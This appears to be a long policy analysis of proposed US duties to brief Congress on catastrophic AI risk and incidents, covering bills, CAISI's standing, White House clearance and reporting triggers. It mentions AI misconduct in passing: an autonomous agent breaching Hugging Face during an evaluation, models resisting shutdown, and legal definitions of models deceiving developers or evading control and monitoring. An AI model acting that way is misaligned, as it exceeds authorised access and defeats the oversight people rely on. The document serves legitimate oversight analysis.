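# Briefing legislators on catastrophic AI risk and critical safety incidents: mandates, information flows and limits

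## What a briefing duty is and who briefs legislators now

A briefing duty is a legal obligation on an official or agency to inform a legislature about a stated subject, either on a set date or when a stated event occurs. Legislatures use these duties to oversee work the executive branch does out of public view, and the United States Congress writes many of them into its annual defence legislation. Some members of Congress now want a similar duty for advanced artificial intelligence. It would require a public body that tests the most capable AI models, or that receives reports when something goes wrong with one, to tell legislators about the chance of a catastrophe and about serious incidents. As far as public accounts show, US federal law contained no such duty in early December 2026.

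"Government centre" here means a public body of this kind. The nearest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and researches their risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces EU rules for general-purpose AI models. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports from AI developers under a 2025 state law.

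### The reporting chain

Every version of the duty depends on the same steps. A frontier developer, defined as a company that trains AI models using more computing power than a threshold set by law, learns of an incident. The company reports it to a government centre, the centre checks the report, and an official tells legislators.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would set up a process for reporting dangerous AI activity from developers to the Department of Commerce and then to Congress. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the department would first designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developer of such a model would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity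 to report it to the department. In the gravest cases, the department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees.

The chain starts with the developer because outsiders cannot see most of these events. A thief who copies a company's model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model and let anyone who has them run it) may leave traces only in that company's systems. When a model resists shutdown in an internal test, the company's own staff are the ones who see it.

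The government centre also matters because a developer has an interest in how its own incidents are described, and Moran's bill lets companies file an incomplete first version and supplement it later. A centre with competent staff can question the developer, compare the filing with other companies' reports, and advise legislators how far to rely on it. A centre without such staff can do little more than forward the company's version under the government's name. Reporting can also fail without any bad faith. If a developer never notices a theft, or judges an odd result too minor to report, it files nothing and legislators don't learn of the incident.

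Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has pitched a draft bill to lawmakers that would add outside evaluators as a second source of information at the start of the reporting chain. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found to the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico in October 2026. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. CNA's account does not mention any step for passing the report on to Congress, which would require a separate decision.

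### A standing risk and a single event

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage in one incident. A model able to guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon would pose this risk even if no one had yet used it that way. Legal texts set different thresholds. According to CNA, the threshold in Anthropic's draft is more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.

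A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to government, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model. The best-known recent candidate is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the platform during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. Whether the breach would legally count depends on how the law is worded. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after the disclosure, covers only incidents outside structured testing, and this breach began inside a test.

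Officials estimate a standing risk from test results that build up over months. The estimate is uncertain, and legislators need someone to explain what has changed since the last one and what would change it again, but the briefing is seldom urgent. In the first hours after an incident, the facts are incomplete and legislators need to ask whether the developer has contained the problem, who else is exposed and which agency is in charge. A legislator who learns of a theft of model weights from the next year's annual report has learned too late to ask those questions. A 48-hour incident notice is also poorly suited to explaining why the probability of a biological attack has risen.

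In practice, incidents and risks overlap. Moran's list of reportable incidents includes events, such as theft of model weights and attempts to evade human oversight. It also includes test findings about risk, such as capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful systems. It makes sense to treat a sudden finding of this kind as urgent, but the official who passes it on will need to say that nothing has happened yet.

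### Four forms of briefing

An official can tell legislators about AI in four main ways, which trade speed against depth and secrecy against open scrutiny.

| Form | Speed | Detail | Secrecy | Chance to ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Hours or days after the event | A few facts, often provisional | Often confined to leaders and committee chairs at first | Little until officials follow up |
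| Periodic report | Fixed schedule, usually yearly | Broad: totals, patterns, trends | Usually public, sometimes with a classified annex | None in the document itself |
| Closed briefing | Days or weeks, once officials have the facts | Deepest on a single case | Behind closed doors, and classified where necessary | Full, for those in the room |
| Public testimony | Weeks or months | Only what a witness can say openly | None | Full, and on the record |

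A notification informs a small number of people that something has happened but gives little detail, so its main use is to let them demand more. They would get it in a closed briefing, where officials can name companies and describe vulnerabilities. Members who attend cannot repeat the sensitive parts in a debate, however, and colleagues who did not attend have to take their word. Public testimony lets voters judge the answers for themselves, and a witness who knows this will be guarded. A periodic report reaches the most readers and creates a record that later legislators can compare year by year, although readers cannot learn which company was involved in an incident if the report gives only anonymised totals.

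For a single serious incident, the natural sequence is a notification, then a closed briefing, then testimony if warranted. A periodic report is better suited to a standing risk, with a closed briefing for material officials cannot publish.

### CAISI's origin and legal standing

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Congress has still not formally authorised the organisation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

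The executive branch created and renamed CAISI without a vote in Congress, and could redirect or close it the same way. Because CAISI has no founding statute, it also has no statutory list of duties to which a briefing duty could be added. Congress does fund it, though modestly, with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

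On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte said this was too little for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The bill is one of several rival plans for CAISI. By mid-September the committee had cleared eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

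### What federal law requires in December 2026

Federal law requires officials to tell Congress certain things about AI, but these duties concern the government's own use of the technology, mainly by the armed forces. The main example is the fiscal year 2026 version of the defence authorisation act, which sets defence policy each year. Section 347 directs the Defense Department to try commercial AI tools in two logistics exercises and to brief Congress by 1 March 2026 on the tools, timelines and measures of success, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025), which summarised the compromise text shortly before it became law. Section 1061 requires the department to report to the defence committees whenever it waives its safeguards on autonomous weapons, giving the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026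 AI Provisions*.

These duties show that Congress knows how to write a briefing requirement for AI, but a legislator who read every resulting document would learn how the military uses the technology and nothing about a theft of model weights at a private laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes more than thirty sections of the act, none of which requires a developer to report an AI incident or CAISI to tell Congress about one. The review is selective, so the absence of such a duty there is weak evidence by itself. Moran also claims in his announcement that the United States has no clear and formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong.

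The defence act for fiscal year 2027 could change part of this. The version the House passed on 22 July 2026 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* says the programme covers the development, testing and operation of AI systems within the Defense Department. It would therefore not cover a fault in a company's unreleased model. A law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), described the plan as the first of its kind and its details as vague. The programme's survival is uncertain because the act is still unfinished. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed it in mid-November among the outgoing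 Congress's unfinished business, and lawmakers were still circulating language to add to it on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

One statute related to AI did pass that week. On 3 December President Trump signed an overhaul of federal permitting under which new data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The statute deals with power and construction, and Neenan's account does not mention model safety.

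Some existing arrangements are voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework through which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also signed a White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027. Information from these commitments goes to auditors, company boards and perhaps the White House, and none of the milestones in CNA's report involves Congress.

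The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the widest scope of the pending bills. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would require incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a catastrophic risk bill had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

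### The case for a duty

Without a briefing duty, legislators depend on what companies disclose, what journalists find and whom they happen to know. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned publicly that the company and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, calling the warning "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risk, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed more than six weeks earlier.

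House members have since begun to build a substitute for official notice. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three co-chairs, plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what happened, according to Lau and colleagues. These contacts may help, but they are not obliged to respond. Letters to companies also have limits, because President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House on congressional requests for information, according to a short notice beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. That puts the White House between legislators and any AI developer with federal contracts, at least on questions about that work.

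Advocates of mandatory reporting mostly argue that the executive branch needs the information. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in support of Moran's bill that the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants mechanisms that identify risks early enough for leaders to respond. Both arguments support the developer's report to Commerce more directly than they support the department's notice to Congress. Hawley comes closer to arguing for informing Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes him calling AI's risks "unchecked and underreported". He presents his bill with Blumenthal, which would make government testing compulsory, as a way for Congress and the public to be "better informed".

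The Hugging Face breach only partly supports this case, because OpenAI disclosed it and Congress did find out. But OpenAI chose when to disclose it and wrote the first account. The number of incidents that companies have not disclosed is unknown, and will probably remain so without compulsory reporting.

### The case against

The most common objection to a briefing duty is the burden. According to Hindustan Times, President Trump has warned that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose its position in the technology race, and OpenAI and other developers have welcomed oversight in public but at times warned in private against steps they consider too burdensome. Most of the burden would come from the developer's obligation to report. Telling Congress afterwards adds little work for a company, but it does add work for the government centre. In an office as small as CAISI, the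 experts who prepare a briefing are likely to be the same people who test the models.

Even advocates of briefing legislators worry about leaks. A report on a stolen model or an unpatched weakness is useful to the next attacker, and each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. Moran acknowledges this risk in his bill, which includes protections for sensitive, classified and security-relevant information.

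Others distrust the warnings. After Coxon's warning, Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn of AI destroying civilisation; Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". On this view, a stream of official warnings would give one side of a political fight material to use. This worry has some merit when a notification goes out before anyone has checked the facts, but official assessments can also reassure people. At the 3 December meeting on the accord, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

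The last objection is that a briefing duty would duplicate existing oversight. Congress already has committees with the power to investigate, and Hawley's subcommittee is using that power on the Hugging Face breach. Semafor, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a new select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. But their complaint is about a rival committee, and a briefing duty could send information to the existing committees instead. Budowich and Trump were likewise talking about regulation in general. Opponents have said much less in public about the narrower proposal that officials should tell legislators what the officials already know.

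## Who should hold the duty

A briefing duty binds the official the statute names. A director who runs tests on AI models can explain the results, but the director's superiors may be able to edit the explanation. A cabinet secretary can speak for a whole department but usually knows far less about the models. Several bills in Congress would establish CAISI in statute or create a rival to it, and they assign the reporting duty to different officials. None of the annual reports these bills would require lists critical safety incidents among its contents.

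### The parts of a briefing clause

A drafter has to decide who owes the duty, which committees receive the information, what the information covers, what form it takes, where the money comes from, how long the duty lasts and what happens after a breach.

The clause should name an office, because when a duty falls on a whole department no individual has to answer for a late report. It should also name the committees that receive the report. If a statute names only "Congress", officials send the report to the presiding officers of the two chambers, who may refer it to a committee whose chair never asked for it. For CAISI the usual recipients are the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversee its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither specialises in intelligence, so a drafter who expects classified findings may want to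 add the intelligence committees.

What legislators learn depends most on the list of subjects. An official under time pressure covers the listed subjects and seldom volunteers others, least of all embarrassing ones. Legislators can receive the information in a written report, an oral briefing or both.

An authorisation permits spending up to a stated amount, but the appropriations committees decide each year how much the centre gets. A sunset clause ends the duty on a set date unless Congress renews it. That forces a review, but reporting can also stop simply because Congress hasn't held a vote.

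None of the reporting clauses in the bills below specifies a consequence for missing a deadline. Members of Congress can seldom enforce a deadline in court, because the Supreme Court held in Raines v. Byrd (1997) that individual members generally lack standing to sue over an injury to the institution. Withholding money is more practical. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 withholds a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until he gives the armed services committees unedited video of military strikes on boats. A briefing clause for AI could similarly withhold part of a department's administrative budget, though taking the money from the people doing the tests would be self-defeating.

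### What the House Science Committee's bill requires

In June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363. According to Modern Action, a website that explains bills to voters, the committee approved an amended substitute, so the final wording may differ from the draft of 16 June.

In that draft, the centre's director would test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The tests could be classified, and would cover dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. The duty to tell Congress falls on someone else, the Secretary of Commerce. Each year the Secretary would send the House Science and Senate Commerce committees a report covering:

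- the centre's budget, and its consultation with other agencies
- its goals, priorities and measures of progress
- the state of international competition, with a comparison of US and adversary capabilities
- gaps in its staffing
- new or emerging AI capabilities that could affect national or economic security

This list does not include incidents. The item on emerging capabilities would let the Secretary explain that models were getting better at helping to design a biological weapon, which is an important part of catastrophic risk. But if a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the Secretary could leave the theft out of that year's report and still comply with the clause. The House Science Committee dealt with incidents in another bill from the same package. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary programme at NIST for reporting AI failures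 and flaws. The committee's summary describes common definitions and a national database but does not mention any report to Congress.

The timing is also weak. The report would be due 90 days after the President submits the annual budget, which is legally due by the first Monday in February. Presidents often miss that date, and a late budget would delay the report too.

Obernolte's bill would let the director send assessments and recommendations directly to the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director could also choose to publish an evaluation, subject to limits on disclosing what companies have shared in confidence. But the bill does not give the director a matching right to write to a congressional committee.

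The bill gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Since testing is voluntary, the Secretary could report only on what developers had agreed to show. Staffing would also limit the report, because the draft lets the Secretary hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on appointments and pay. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap but withdrew it, along with his amendment on funding.

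Michael Kratsios, who directs the President's science office, told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre's funding had stayed at $10 million for three years. The bill would double that to $20 million a year if the appropriations committees provided the money. The bill authorises funding through fiscal year 2032, but the section creating the centre ends five years after enactment. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis about three months into fiscal year 2032.

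### The rival bills

Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June to gather comments, FedScoop reported. Section 102 would give the duty to CAISI's director, who is closer to the work and would send the annual report to the same two committees. The report would cover similar topics, plus trends in computing, energy supply, chips and workforce. It would again omit incidents, which is harder to defend here because another section would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the director. State attorneys general could opt in to receive those incident reports, but that provision does not extend to congressional committees.

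The draft opens one other route to Congress. The director would license independent verification organisations, outside bodies that audit developers' safety measures, and would make recommendations to Congress and the President where the audits warranted them. The director could recommend a change in the law without describing the event that prompted it. The later FRONTIER Act has its own rules on incidents.

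Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) on 27 April as H.R. 8516. Under the bill, NIST's director would run CAISI, personally or through a designee, and report each year only on the centre's budget and goals. Section 112 would expressly require the director to brief Congress within a year of enactment, but only on how the government could support industry's work on technical standards, including by hosting standards meetings in the United States.

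Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closest to a duty to brief legislators on catastrophic risk. Its stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI. It would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over model weights, code and training data on request. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to summarise test results, including any sign that models could serve as weapons, copy themselves or deceive their operators.

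Even this bill would not expressly require the Secretary to report an incident that had happened. It defines "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, but the programme uses the definition to estimate how likely such incidents are. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. As of June 2026, LegisLetter showed no action on it after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

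Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, whose published text has no bill number. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, with members from NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Commerce Department, as well as outside experts, some from AI companies. The board would identify which capabilities pose a serious risk and recommend good practice to developers, but it would have no duty to report to Congress. Other officials would send committees several one-off reports, mostly about software vulnerabilities that AI systems find or contain.

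The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would also put CAISI into law. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced it with two colleagues in February. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* lists its main provisions, none of which is a duty to tell Congress about incidents.

| Bill | Who would report, and to whom | Regular contents | Authorised money | Ends after | Last known status |
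|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce Secretary, to House Science and Senate Commerce | Budget, goals, competition, staffing, emerging capabilities | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | 5 years | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, section 102 | CAISI director, to the same committees | As above, plus trends in computing, energy, chips and workforce | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | 3 years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
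| American Leadership in AI Act | NIST director, to the same committees | Budget and goals | $10 million, 2027 only | 6 years | Introduced, April 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Secretary, to Congress | Test results and proposals for oversight | None stated | 7 years | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | The board would owe no report | None | None stated | No date stated | Published text without a number |

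As far as public accounts show, neither the White House accord with six AI companies nor the new Super Intelligence Force obliges anyone to inform Congress. President Trump chose Jay Clayton to head the force in October. Committees can invite Clayton to testify, but he can decline unless they subpoena him.

### How the White House can shape a briefing

Whichever executive official holds the duty, the White House will normally see the text before Congress does. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, runs a clearance process under a standing instruction called Circular A-19. An agency that wants to testify or comment on a bill sends its draft to OMB, which circulates it to other agencies and White House offices, collects objections and tells the agency what to change. The agency may send the text to Congress only after OMB clears it. The circular also covers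 any legislative proposal in an agency's annual report, and White House staff review many other reports that statutes require.

Clearance catches errors and stops one agency from promising Congress something that the President opposes, but it can also remove the information legislators most need. In October 2007, White House reviewers cut much of the detail from testimony on the health effects of climate change drafted by Julie Gerberding, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If a CAISI director wanted to warn a committee about a model, officials who see the centre's job differently could cut the warning in the same way. Kratsios has said that the most important thing for CAISI is to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, and his office would probably comment on the draft testimony.

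Executive privilege is the President's claim to withhold certain internal communications from Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court recognised it in United States v. Nixon (1974) but held that it is not absolute. The claim is strongest for advice and deliberation, and weaker for plain facts. The President would have a better case for withholding a memo in which CAISI's director urges the National Security Council to delay a model's release than for withholding a test result showing that the model can escape its controls. The direct line in Obernolte's bill would therefore produce documents that Congress might find especially hard to obtain.

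Disputes over executive privilege can also take years. In 2012 President Obama asserted privilege over Justice Department documents about a failed operation to track smuggled guns, and the resulting lawsuit was settled in 2019. An AI model released at the start of a dispute that long would be obsolete well before it ended.

A President can also weaken a reporting duty when signing it into law, by issuing a signing statement, a written comment that often explains how the executive will read the law. The pandemic relief act of March 2020 created a special inspector general and required that official to tell Congress without delay if an agency unreasonably refused a request for information. President Trump said in his signing statement that his administration would not treat the clause as allowing reports to Congress without presidential supervision. Such a statement does not change the statute,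 but an official deciding whether to send an awkward report will know what the White House expects.

### Statutes that bypass clearance

Congress has freed some agencies from this process. One statute bars any official from requiring the Federal Reserve Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several other financial regulators to get approval for testimony or legislative recommendations before sending them to Congress. To use this exemption, the agency must state that the views are its own and not necessarily the President's. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, must send Congress a copy of its testimony and budget requests at the same time as it sends them to the White House. Circular A-19 exempts agencies that have such a right by law.

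Those are mostly independent agencies led by several members, whereas CAISI is a small office inside a department. Its nearest precedent is the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the Internal Revenue Service. The Treasury Secretary appoints the advocate, who sends two reports a year directly to the tax committees. By statute, the IRS commissioner, the Treasury and OMB cannot review or comment on the reports first.

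A gentler version lets the superior comment on a report but not suppress it. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem in a department reports it to the department's head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, has long objected to direct reporting to Congress. It argues that because the Constitution gives the President executive power, he must be able to supervise the subordinates he answers for, and that he cannot do so if Congress orders them to send it material he has not seen. The office took this view in 1982 about the Federal Aviation Administration. In 2008 it considered a statute that told the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report without prior comment or amendment by the department or OMB. The office concluded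 that superiors could still comment on a draft, provided the officer remained free to send a version that ignored the comments. It added that the statute would have to yield if it obliged the officer to disregard the President's own review.

Supporters of direct reporting can reply that the President loses very little. He can still direct the officer's other work, publish a rebuttal or, in most cases, dismiss the officer. Congress also has the power to gather information for its own work, which the Supreme Court upheld in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927). The office's opinions guide executive agencies but do not bind the courts, which have had few occasions to rule on the point.

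The objection is strongest against recommendations for new laws, because the Constitution gives the President the task of recommending measures to Congress. It applies less to a notice that someone has stolen a model's weights, which contains no recommendation. A drafter could reduce the legal risk by putting the facts of an incident and any policy proposals in separate documents. This would not fully satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, because its 2008 opinion concerned reports on an officer's activities.

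### Weighing the candidates

CAISI's director would know the most, because the director's staff run the tests, talk to the developers and can tell a minor fault from a dangerous one. Access is voluntary under Obernolte's bill, while the Great American draft would require developers to report incidents. Independence is the weak point, because under both texts the Secretary of Commerce appoints the director, who has no protection from dismissal.

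The Secretary can call on the whole department and ask other cabinet members for help, and committees can hold a Senate-confirmed Secretary publicly responsible for a bad report. But the Secretary depends on the centre for the technical content and is closest to the President. The Commerce Secretary also has the job of promoting American industry, including the companies in question. A Secretary of Energy would have less of this conflict and could draw on national laboratories with long experience of classified weapons work.

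Passing information through a political appointee is risky even when the law sets a deadline. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump to be urgent. The law gave the acting Director of National Intelligence seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. He withheld it, and the Office of Legal Counsel advised that he did not have to send it. The committees received it about three weeks after the deadline, and only because the inspector general had told them it existed.

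An earlier bill proposed an official with both the director's knowledge and the Secretary's standing. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI safety, who would have reviewed models before release, reported the outcomes to Congress every year and studied new risks every two years. Senate committees routinely ask nominees to promise to testify when called, which gives legislators some hold over the official from the start. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the bill shortly before he retired, and it lapsed in January 2025.

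A separate board can bring in outside expertise and spread the responsibility for an unwelcome finding. Members of Warner's board would have top-secret clearances and access to intelligence on threats, but not access to the models, which developers would give to the NSA 21 days before release. Some members would come from AI companies and would have to withdraw from decisions that benefited their employers, which could leave out the people who knew most about an incident.

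The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed by House Republicans, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA to examine major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A majority of the board's members would have to vote to open a case. That process might work for a careful account months after an incident, but it is too slow for a first notice to legislators.

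Any such board needs a statutory basis. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an expert panel established under an executive order, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, is the most independent candidate. It audits federal agencies, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the President. GAO has a legal right to agency records but has sometimes struggled to enforce that right. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force. It has no general right to AI companies' records and does not test frontier models. Congress could not easily turn it into a regulator either, because the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986)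 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO is better placed to check whoever holds the duty. It could compare the incident reports in CAISI's files with those the committees had received, and tell the committees about any that were missing.

The director should probably hold the duty, if the statute provides a direct route to the committees. The clause could require the director to send each report and notification without prior approval from any other officer, while letting the Secretary attach comments. This follows the Taxpayer Advocate's arrangement, except that the Secretary's right to comment makes it somewhat easier to defend against the constitutional objection. The director could still lose the job for sending an unwelcome report. Congress could require advance notice of a dismissal, as it does for inspectors general, but that protection has proved weak.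 In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

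## What triggers a briefing and how fast it must come

After an incident, the developer has a set time to tell the government, which then has a set time to tell legislators. Recent American texts give the developer hours or days. They often give the government up to a year, and for some incidents they set no deadline for telling legislators.

Two House bills and two state laws show the range of triggers and deadlines. The bills are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, and Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature later amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

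The FRONTIER Act may change before a vote. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version and, according to Targeted News Service, promised that the full text would follow. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until it does, the July text is the only version with exact triggers and deadlines.

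### Definitions of catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
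- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The single-incident rule excludes some large harms. A model that carried out a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price also does not count as property damage. The bill excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a briefing based on this definition would not have to cover risks from the government's own lawful use of AI.

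California's definition uses the same figures and nearly the same wording. One difference is that its weapons clause covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but does not mention cyber weapons. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model still counts. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amendments brought New York's definitions close to California's.

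Moran's bill, which does not use the term and contains no casualty figure or dollar amount, covers activity that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set capability thresholds and designate the models that meet them, and no developer would have to report before then. Leaving these decisions to the Secretary lets the government adjust the rules as models change, but it also makes the law's scope depend on a Secretary who may be slow to designate any models.

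### Incidents that count without harm

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events: (1) someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out; (2) a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; (3) the developer loses control of the model; or (4) the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the second has to involve actual harm.

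California lists the same four events, but it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York's amended list closely follows California's.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or theft | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm, including credible attempts | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
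| Loss of control | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm, as an attempt to evade oversight or resist shutdown | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable without harm | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | No separate category | Reportable |
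| Dangerous capability | Not an incident | Reportable without harm | Not an incident |
| Near miss | Not listed | Reportable if only luck prevented serious harm | Not listed |

The injury test matters most in practice when someone steals model weights. A thief who takes them in March might first use them in an attack in October, in another country, and investigators might never connect the attack to the theft. Under California's definition, the developer would not have to report the theft in March. Legislators who rely on that trigger could learn of the theft only after someone was hurt, if at all.

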